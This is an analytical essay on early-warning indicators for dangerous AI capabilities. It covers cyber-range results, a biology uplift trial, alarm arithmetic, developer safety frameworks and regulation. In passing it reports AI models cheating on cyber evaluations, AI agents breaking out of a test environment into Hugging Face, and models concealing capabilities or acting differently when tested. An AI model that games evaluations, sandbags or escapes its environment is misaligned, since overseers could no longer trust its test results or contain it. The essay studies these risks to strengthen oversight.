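GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the doubling time AISI estimated in February held, the length of task that models could complete more than doubled while AISI was building the range.

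GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median successful run of 15.4 hours and $168 against 42.6 hours and $429. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made the task easier than an attack on a real company:

- The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms.
- AISI had turned off some Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation.
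- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to someone who has got around them. Ordinary customers should get much less help. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

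Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate under these conditions could be as low as about 74%. The success rate on a network with active defenders is unknown.

The change from no successes to 12 out of 12 also makes the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra hard to judge. Zero Energy is in effect a single task, so it can show only whether a model is above or below one level of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of the size of the gain. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the models 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On the logistic scale from the section on ceilings, that is a gain of about 1.2 units, which is large but much less dramatic than a jump from 0% to 100%.

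### Software flaws and attacks

The first large change outside the tests was a rise in the number of software flaws that companies disclosed. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview's release.

AI ability is only one possible cause of the rise in disclosures. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix flaws. The number they found depends on both how much they searched and how good the model was. If they doubled their hours of searching and the model made each hour 75% more productive, disclosures would rise 3.5-fold. Organisations also choose when to disclose, so some flaws disclosed in June may have been found in earlier months. Records of who found each flaw, with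 what tool and in how many hours, would help to separate these causes.

Disclosed flaws are also a poor measure of harm, because disclosure usually comes with a fix. The June figure is better evidence that AI had become useful for finding flaws, which both attackers and defenders can do.

Sceptics argued in the spring that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. According to Epoch AI, their case was that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. For several months the evidence seemed to support them, although in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody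 had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The evidence had changed two months later, when the NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with software built to let AI agents test a network's security. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

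The sceptics were still partly right. The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a much smaller change than one might expect from the range results, in which models found their own way through a hardened network.

"A marked rise" is also an official judgement rather than a count. The new tools are easy to detect, so investigators may notice a larger share of the attacks that use them than of other attacks. After a summer of warnings, investigators may also have been looking harder for signs of AI.

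### How much lead time the tests gave

The table sets the test results beside events outside the tests:

| Date | Tests | Outside the tests |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Models begin to solve expert-level exercises | |
| Autumn 2025 | | Anthropic reports a spying campaign run almost entirely by AI |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | Anthropic's partners are already using it to find flaws |
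| May 2026 | Newer version finishes Cooling Tower | |
| June 2026 | | 21 organisations disclose about 1,500 serious flaws |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models match closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier | AI agents break into Hugging Face, an AI platform, from a test environment |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra solves 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models have solved Zero Energy | |

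Attacks rose about five months after the first finished range. Anyone who waited for the Five Eyes warning in June had about three months' notice.

However, the attackers were probably not using anything as capable as Mythos Preview. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the new tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In July the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. If models of that level drove the rise in September, frontier models had already had the ability for about ten months. The important change over those months was that it became cheaper and easier to get. The Decoder reports that a long cyber-range test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

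The delay before open-weight models catch up is therefore part of the lead time. In July, AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between about March and June 2027. This forecast is weak because AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps.

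Developers can give earlier notice than public tests. OpenAI's August warning about Astra came almost four months before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

The spying campaign is the clearest case of the ranges failing to give warning. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) dates Anthropic's report of the campaign to autumn 2025, about half a year before any model finished a range. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in cyber defence, but the date is not a matter of opinion. The campaign was possible so early because a person can help a model past the steps it cannot do. A test that requires the model to finish alone will therefore detect the danger later than one that measures what a skilled person and a model can do together. Scores on the expert-level exercises did rise first, by about six months, but few people would have recognised a new score on short exercises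 as a warning of real espionage.

### Biology: high scores and a laboratory trial

The main written tests in biology include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which cover factual knowledge and short research tasks done on a computer. According to research cited in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), by 2025 the best models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. The paper reports the largest randomised trial of its kind, which tested whether that knowledge would help someone in a laboratory.

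The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their filters for blocking dangerous biology questions were turned off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

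The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
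| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often and about six days sooner, but the difference in success rate narrowly missed significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is less reliable because attendance could depend on how well the work was going.

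The 1.42-fold estimate combines results from all the tasks because each had few successes. Hong and colleagues estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, a sign of modest help that mostly didn't show up in the final success rates.

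The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors that an expert can often spot but a novice may miss. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

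### What the null result can show

The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. If the success rate without AI was 6.6%, the interval for the main result is consistent with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial is consistent with their estimate of the relative benefit. But 27% was far too high for the AI group, where four of 77 people succeeded, a result that is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. The tasks were much harder for novices than almost anyone had predicted, with or without AI.

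For the models of mid-2025, the trial is good evidence against the strong claim that a model that beats experts on written tests would enable most novices to do the laboratory work. It also makes it unlikely that these models provide a very large benefit on a typical task. These limits are useful to anyone who would otherwise have only benchmark scores.

The trial shows much less about later models. Its best model, GPT-5, was available only for the last two weeks. By November 2026 the record on Epoch's capabilities index was 24 points above GPT-5's score. The index consists mostly of mathematics and programming tests, so nobody can tell from those points how much more newer models would help in the laboratory. But at least one weakness that Hong and colleagues observed, errors in DNA sequences, is the kind that better models or specialised software could correct. They cite a newer biology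 system that makes far fewer such errors, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist who can recognise a bad suggestion might gain more from the same model. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. Success in the trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could manage the whole process.

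### Why cyber tests gave a clearer warning

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tests | Best models near the ceiling of AISI's short tasks by May 2026 | Models ahead of experts on written tests by 2025 |
| More realistic test | Simulated networks, first solved in April 2026 | Laboratory trial in summer 2025, no significant benefit |
| Change in the world | More flaws disclosed in June 2026, more attacks from September | No comparable outcome to set against the tests |
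| Lead time | About 5 months from the first finished range | Cannot be calculated |

Part of the contrast comes from timing. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and no model of that period could finish The Last Ones either. In both fields, models that summer scored high on simple tests and failed realistic ones. After that, cybersecurity got new realistic tests every few months and biology did not, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the models' abilities and how much from the testing.

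Part of the difference between the two fields lies in the work itself. A model can carry out a cyberattack alone, using the same commands in a test as on a real network. In the biology trial, the model could only advise, and a person had to do the work by hand. The Frontier Model Forum calls a skill a bottleneck if an attack would fail without it. If hands-on skill is the bottleneck, a model can keep improving on written tests without making an attack much more likely. The danger could rise quickly once models got better at teaching that skill, or once laboratory robots removed the need for it, and written tests would not detect either change.

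Success is also easier to check on a computer than in a laboratory. A program can confirm within seconds that a model controls the target system. This check is not foolproof, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, but reviewers can replay every command. In the laboratory, participants waited up to a day for DNA results, and growing cells through the required stages took many days.

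Fast feedback helps models as well as evaluators. On Zero Energy, a model could test an idea, see it fail and try another within the same run. Developers can also use automatically checked hacking tasks for reinforcement learning, which is much harder to do with laboratory experiments that take weeks. Hacking ability may therefore grow faster than the ability to give practical laboratory help, and it is also easier to measure.

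The resources needed to repeat a realistic test differ even more. Twelve successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price, although building the range took five months. The biology trial used roughly 22,600 hours of participants' time, plus a secure laboratory, materials and staff, but was still too small to detect a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the first session, and by then developers had replaced every model in the trial with a stronger one.

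## What a reliable early-warning set would need

In cybersecurity, the tests gave about five months' warning of a rise in attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how long defenders need to prepare and whether they believe the warning. Evaluators can estimate both in advance, at least roughly.

### How much an alarm proves

An indicator's hit rate is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe models it flags. Suppose 5% of new frontier models have some dangerous ability, and a test has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, would be dangerous.

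| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% |
| One alarm | 32% |
| Alarms from two independent tests | 81% |
| Alarms from two tests with shared flaws | 36% |
| One test, no alarm | 0.6% |

The 36% figure holds if the additional test repeats 80% of the original test's false alarms and 95% of its hits. Two written biology exams could easily overlap this much, because a model that knows the theory but gives poor laboratory advice would set off both. A written exam and a laboratory trial are much less likely to share a flaw.

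After one alarm, when the chance of danger is 32%, a precaution that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth up to $320 million. After two independent alarms, it is worth up to $810 million. Extra testing and tighter access cost far less than delaying a release, so they can start sooner.

### Scoring indicators as economists do

Economists have built warning systems of this kind for currency crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, monitored measures that tend to behave unusually before a crisis, such as exports. When one of them crosses its threshold, they treat it as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They set the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises, and this kind of research scores each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

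noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / hit rate

The test above has a ratio of 0.11. At a ratio of 1, alarms are as common in safe cases as in dangerous ones, so they carry no information. Dividing the odds of danger before the alarm by the ratio gives the odds after it. Here, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is the same 32% probability as before.

The ratio does not show how many dangers an indicator misses. A test with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2% has an excellent ratio of 0.05, and about half of its alarms are correct. But it misses 60% of dangerous models. Evaluators testing for a weapon-related ability should therefore publish the hit rate beside the ratio.

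Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that an early-warning system for currency crises anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. AI evaluators have far fewer past cases to learn from than economists do. Even an indicator that predicted all three large surprises since 2021 could have a true hit rate as low as 29%. Evaluators can get more cases by applying a proposed trigger to older models, whose later record they know. They can also train a model to hide a skill and check whether the test finds it.

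### How early the alarm must sound

The alarm has to sound while models are still well short of the danger level. If the measure doubles every d months and preparation takes m months:

alarm level = danger level × 2^(−m/d)

On METR's longer tasks, the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 2.5 times during nine months of preparation, so the alarm has to sound at 18% of the danger level. If an ability became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm level would be about 7 hours.

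This assumes constant testing. A model can cross the alarm level the day after a test, so the interval between tests counts as lost preparation time, and the exponent becomes −(m + interval)/d. With nine months of preparation, the alarm levels are:

| Doubling time | Constant testing | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 4.7 months | 27% | 17% | 11% |
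| 7 months | 41% | 30% | 23% |

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that one round of tests had finished three days late and that it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. The reason is sound, but at the fastest doubling time in the table, the change would lower the alarm level from 10% to 6%. Running a quick automated test every month, and a careful one whenever the quick one raises concern, would avoid most of that drop.

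The alarm level also has to be lowered to correct for weak elicitation. If a test shows only half of what a model can do, an alarm level of 10% has to drop to 5%. Anthropic admitted in its review of its first year under the policy that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

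The formula works for measures such as time horizons, where twice the number means twice the length. On Epoch's capabilities index, the margin is instead a number of points subtracted from the danger level. If progress is 14 points a year, preparation takes nine months and tests run every three months, the alarm has to sound 14 points below the danger level. If progress has doubled to 28 points a year, the margin is 28 points.

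A sudden jump can be larger than any of these margins. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was at about twelve times the trend level on hacking tasks. If its level had been the danger level, a model on the trend would have been at about 8% of that level, too low to trigger an alarm set at 10%.

### From canaries to company thresholds

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes choosing the warning signs in advance. Experts map which advances depend on which others. An advance that many others depend on is called a "canary", after the birds miners used to detect bad air. The map shows which advances to watch for, but not how high a score should cause concern.

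*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) focuses on testing individual models. It proposes that developers test a model's abilities, such as hacking or strong manipulation, and its tendency to use them for harm. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

Developers' safety frameworks attached consequences to such tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment, ordered from the fewest resources required to the most. A developer can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, or simulate much of an attack. The comparison is enough for a model well behind the frontier, but for a new frontier model there may be no equally capable model already judged safe.

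Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- people rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results;
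- it can automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, starting with AI itself.

The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, where public tests have given the clearest warning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does cover them, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical rating would trigger. If a company waits for a warning before designing its response, the design work uses up lead time.

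In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Under a rule like this, evaluators give a warning when they cannot show that a model is safe, even if they have not yet shown that it is dangerous. This raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The rule suits abilities that take months to test properly, as long as the initial response imposes little burden.

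Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the formula above. Its first version, from 2024, called for early-warning tests that would flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next round. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

Anthropic once had a sixfold safety buffer of its own, but admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. At the 24-fold yearly growth in effective compute from the earlier example, a sixfold buffer would last less than seven months. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The distance needed depends on the preparation time and the rate of progress.

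The consequences of an alarm have also become weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and that one executive argued unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy still promises delay, but only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, an alarm at Anthropic now leads mainly to planned safeguards and published reports.

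### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to turn an indicator into a timely alarm. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. The baseline is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold.

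Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows Anthropic's statements through the company's stock-market filings:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators point to a speed-up of less than twofold |
| 26 October | It may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
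| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the pace of research.

The private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible, given that the 95% interval for METR's own main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

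METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it by then, the declaration came almost four months late. Four days before the declaration, Cotra argued that METR's findings already met Anthropic's definition.

Using expectations is the right choice for an early warning, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind the models is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted them from METR's assessment, and the filing does not explain which future models it refers to or how large a speed-up is expected. Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

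Anthropic could give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator and publish them once they would no longer help competitors. After a few years, anyone could calculate the forecasts' hit rate and false-alarm rate.

An earlier threshold would also help. Anthropic wants its strongest safeguards in place at a twofold speed-up, so an alarm at that level leaves no time to build them. The policy suggests that earlier thresholds with milder responses may be sensible. The indicator that METR put at 1.97 would have set off an alarm at 1.5 by August.

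### What the law requires

Regulation in California, New York and the EU has built on company frameworks, according to GovAI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

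The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. That is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a lead time. None sets a minimum hit rate or requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, so a developer can comply with all of them and still warn too late.

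### Access to internal evidence

Some of the best early evidence comes from models that only their developers can use. A developer may run a new model for months before release, so a warning system has to start with the first substantial internal use. Anthropic's policy partly does this by committing the company to an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed.

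For everything else, outsiders depend on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and external reviewers have another 30 days to comment. About eight months can therefore pass between a change inside the company and independent public comment on it. In that time, a measure that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost fivefold.

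External review is also optional in many cases. The policy automatically requires it only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, as judged by Anthropic's chief executive, its officer for the policy, its board or the trust that helps oversee the company. The trust can request a review of any report, but that review may be private. Anthropic declared the threshold met but maintains that its newest released model does not meet it, so it is unclear whether the November declaration triggers the automatic requirement.

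Anthropic has allowed more scrutiny than it had to. METR received unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for another review (METR, 2026). Such access lets reviewers disagree with a company using the same evidence. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

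Redactions still limit what outsiders can learn, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. It would be better to let the reviewer publish a few agreed numbers, such as the estimated speed-up and its range, whatever they turned out to be. This would show the public whether a warning had been triggered while letting companies keep their training methods secret.

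### Five indicators with different weaknesses

A practical set would combine indicators that fail for different reasons. The triggers below are based on the arithmetic and the few recorded cases, so evaluators should revise them as more evidence comes in.

| Indicator | Trigger | Frequency | Owner | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor skills | About 10% of the danger level | Monthly, and during large training runs | Developer's testing team, separate from the model's builders | Tests saturate, and some abilities may lack precursors |
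| End-to-end tasks | Half the steps completed alone, or one full success with a skilled person's help | Every three months, and before wide internal use | Government institute | Simulations often lack active defenders |
| Uplift studies | A trial cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in success | Yearly, and after a precursor alarm | Independent laboratory | Results arrive after newer models |
| Internal research speed | 1.5 times the baseline, observed or expected | Monthly | Developer, with an outside evaluator who sees unredacted data | Forecasts are secret, and the indices favour mathematics and code |
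| Incidents | One confirmed case of AI doing something that tests had rated beyond it | Continuous | National cyber or health agency | Harm may come before the warning |

With monthly tests and nine months of preparation, the precursor alarm could sound at 15% of the danger level. Lowering it to 10% would compensate for tests that show only about two-thirds of a model's ability. The developer has to run these tests because no one else has the model during training, but a government institute should supply some private tasks.

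The trigger of half the steps is based on one case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of AISI's first simulated network on average, two months before another model finished it. Because two months is short, the trigger also includes success with human help. The AI-run spying campaign of 2025 happened before any model could finish such a network alone.

Uplift studies need larger samples or easier tasks. If 7% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If half succeed without AI, about 270 are enough. Researchers could therefore measure intermediate steps that many novices can complete without AI, as well as the whole process. Even then, these studies are too slow to provide the first warning, and are more useful for checking whether a rise in scores on written tests matters in practice.

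Estimates of research speed should rely only a little on staff surveys, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's developer trial showed. The number of completed experiments, the computing power they used and results on a fixed set of research tasks are harder to misjudge.

Incidents usually happen some time after models gain the abilities involved, but they can show that the other tests overestimate what attackers need or underestimate what models can do. Investigators should record which model the attacker used, how much a person helped and whether the attack would have failed without AI.

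An early-warning set also needs a rule for how many alarms should trigger major action. If each of five independent indicators has a 10% false-alarm rate, a safe model has a 41% chance of setting off at least one. Requiring two alarms cuts that to 8%. Even if each indicator catches only 60% of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 91% chance of setting off at least two. One alarm could then lead to further tests and tighter access, and two to stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

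Those figures depend on the indicators being independent, but a model that recognises when evaluators are testing it may behave differently, which could make several indicators unreliable at once. Incidents and records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this than formal tests.

### Objections

Repeated false alarms may teach people to ignore the system. With the test described at the start, two alarms in three would be false. Successful prevention makes the record look even worse, because a danger that safeguards averted looks much like one that never existed. The two-alarm rule reduces this problem but does not remove it. Evaluators should publish the expected false-alarm rate beforehand, so that false alarms are not a surprise, and keep early responses modest enough to repeat. For an ability that could cause mass deaths, a few unnecessary months of extra security are easier to defend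 than a missed warning.

Thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. A company could test with a weak setup, choose a favorable baseline or report 1.97 as "less than 2". Models may also distort results by concealing their capabilities, which OpenAI made a research category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Outside testers with private tasks make manipulation harder. Publishing the estimate and its range also helps, because readers can then see that a result just below the threshold barely differs from one just above it. Determined cheating would still be difficult to detect without access to the developer's records.

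Some abilities may arrive without precursors, which is the hardest objection to answer. Training many small models may reveal some abrupt changes early. But if a fifth of dangerous abilities have no detectable precursor, the 90% hit rate falls to 72%, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a test gives no warning rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. For the most severe harms, developers therefore need some safeguards in place before any test gives a warning.
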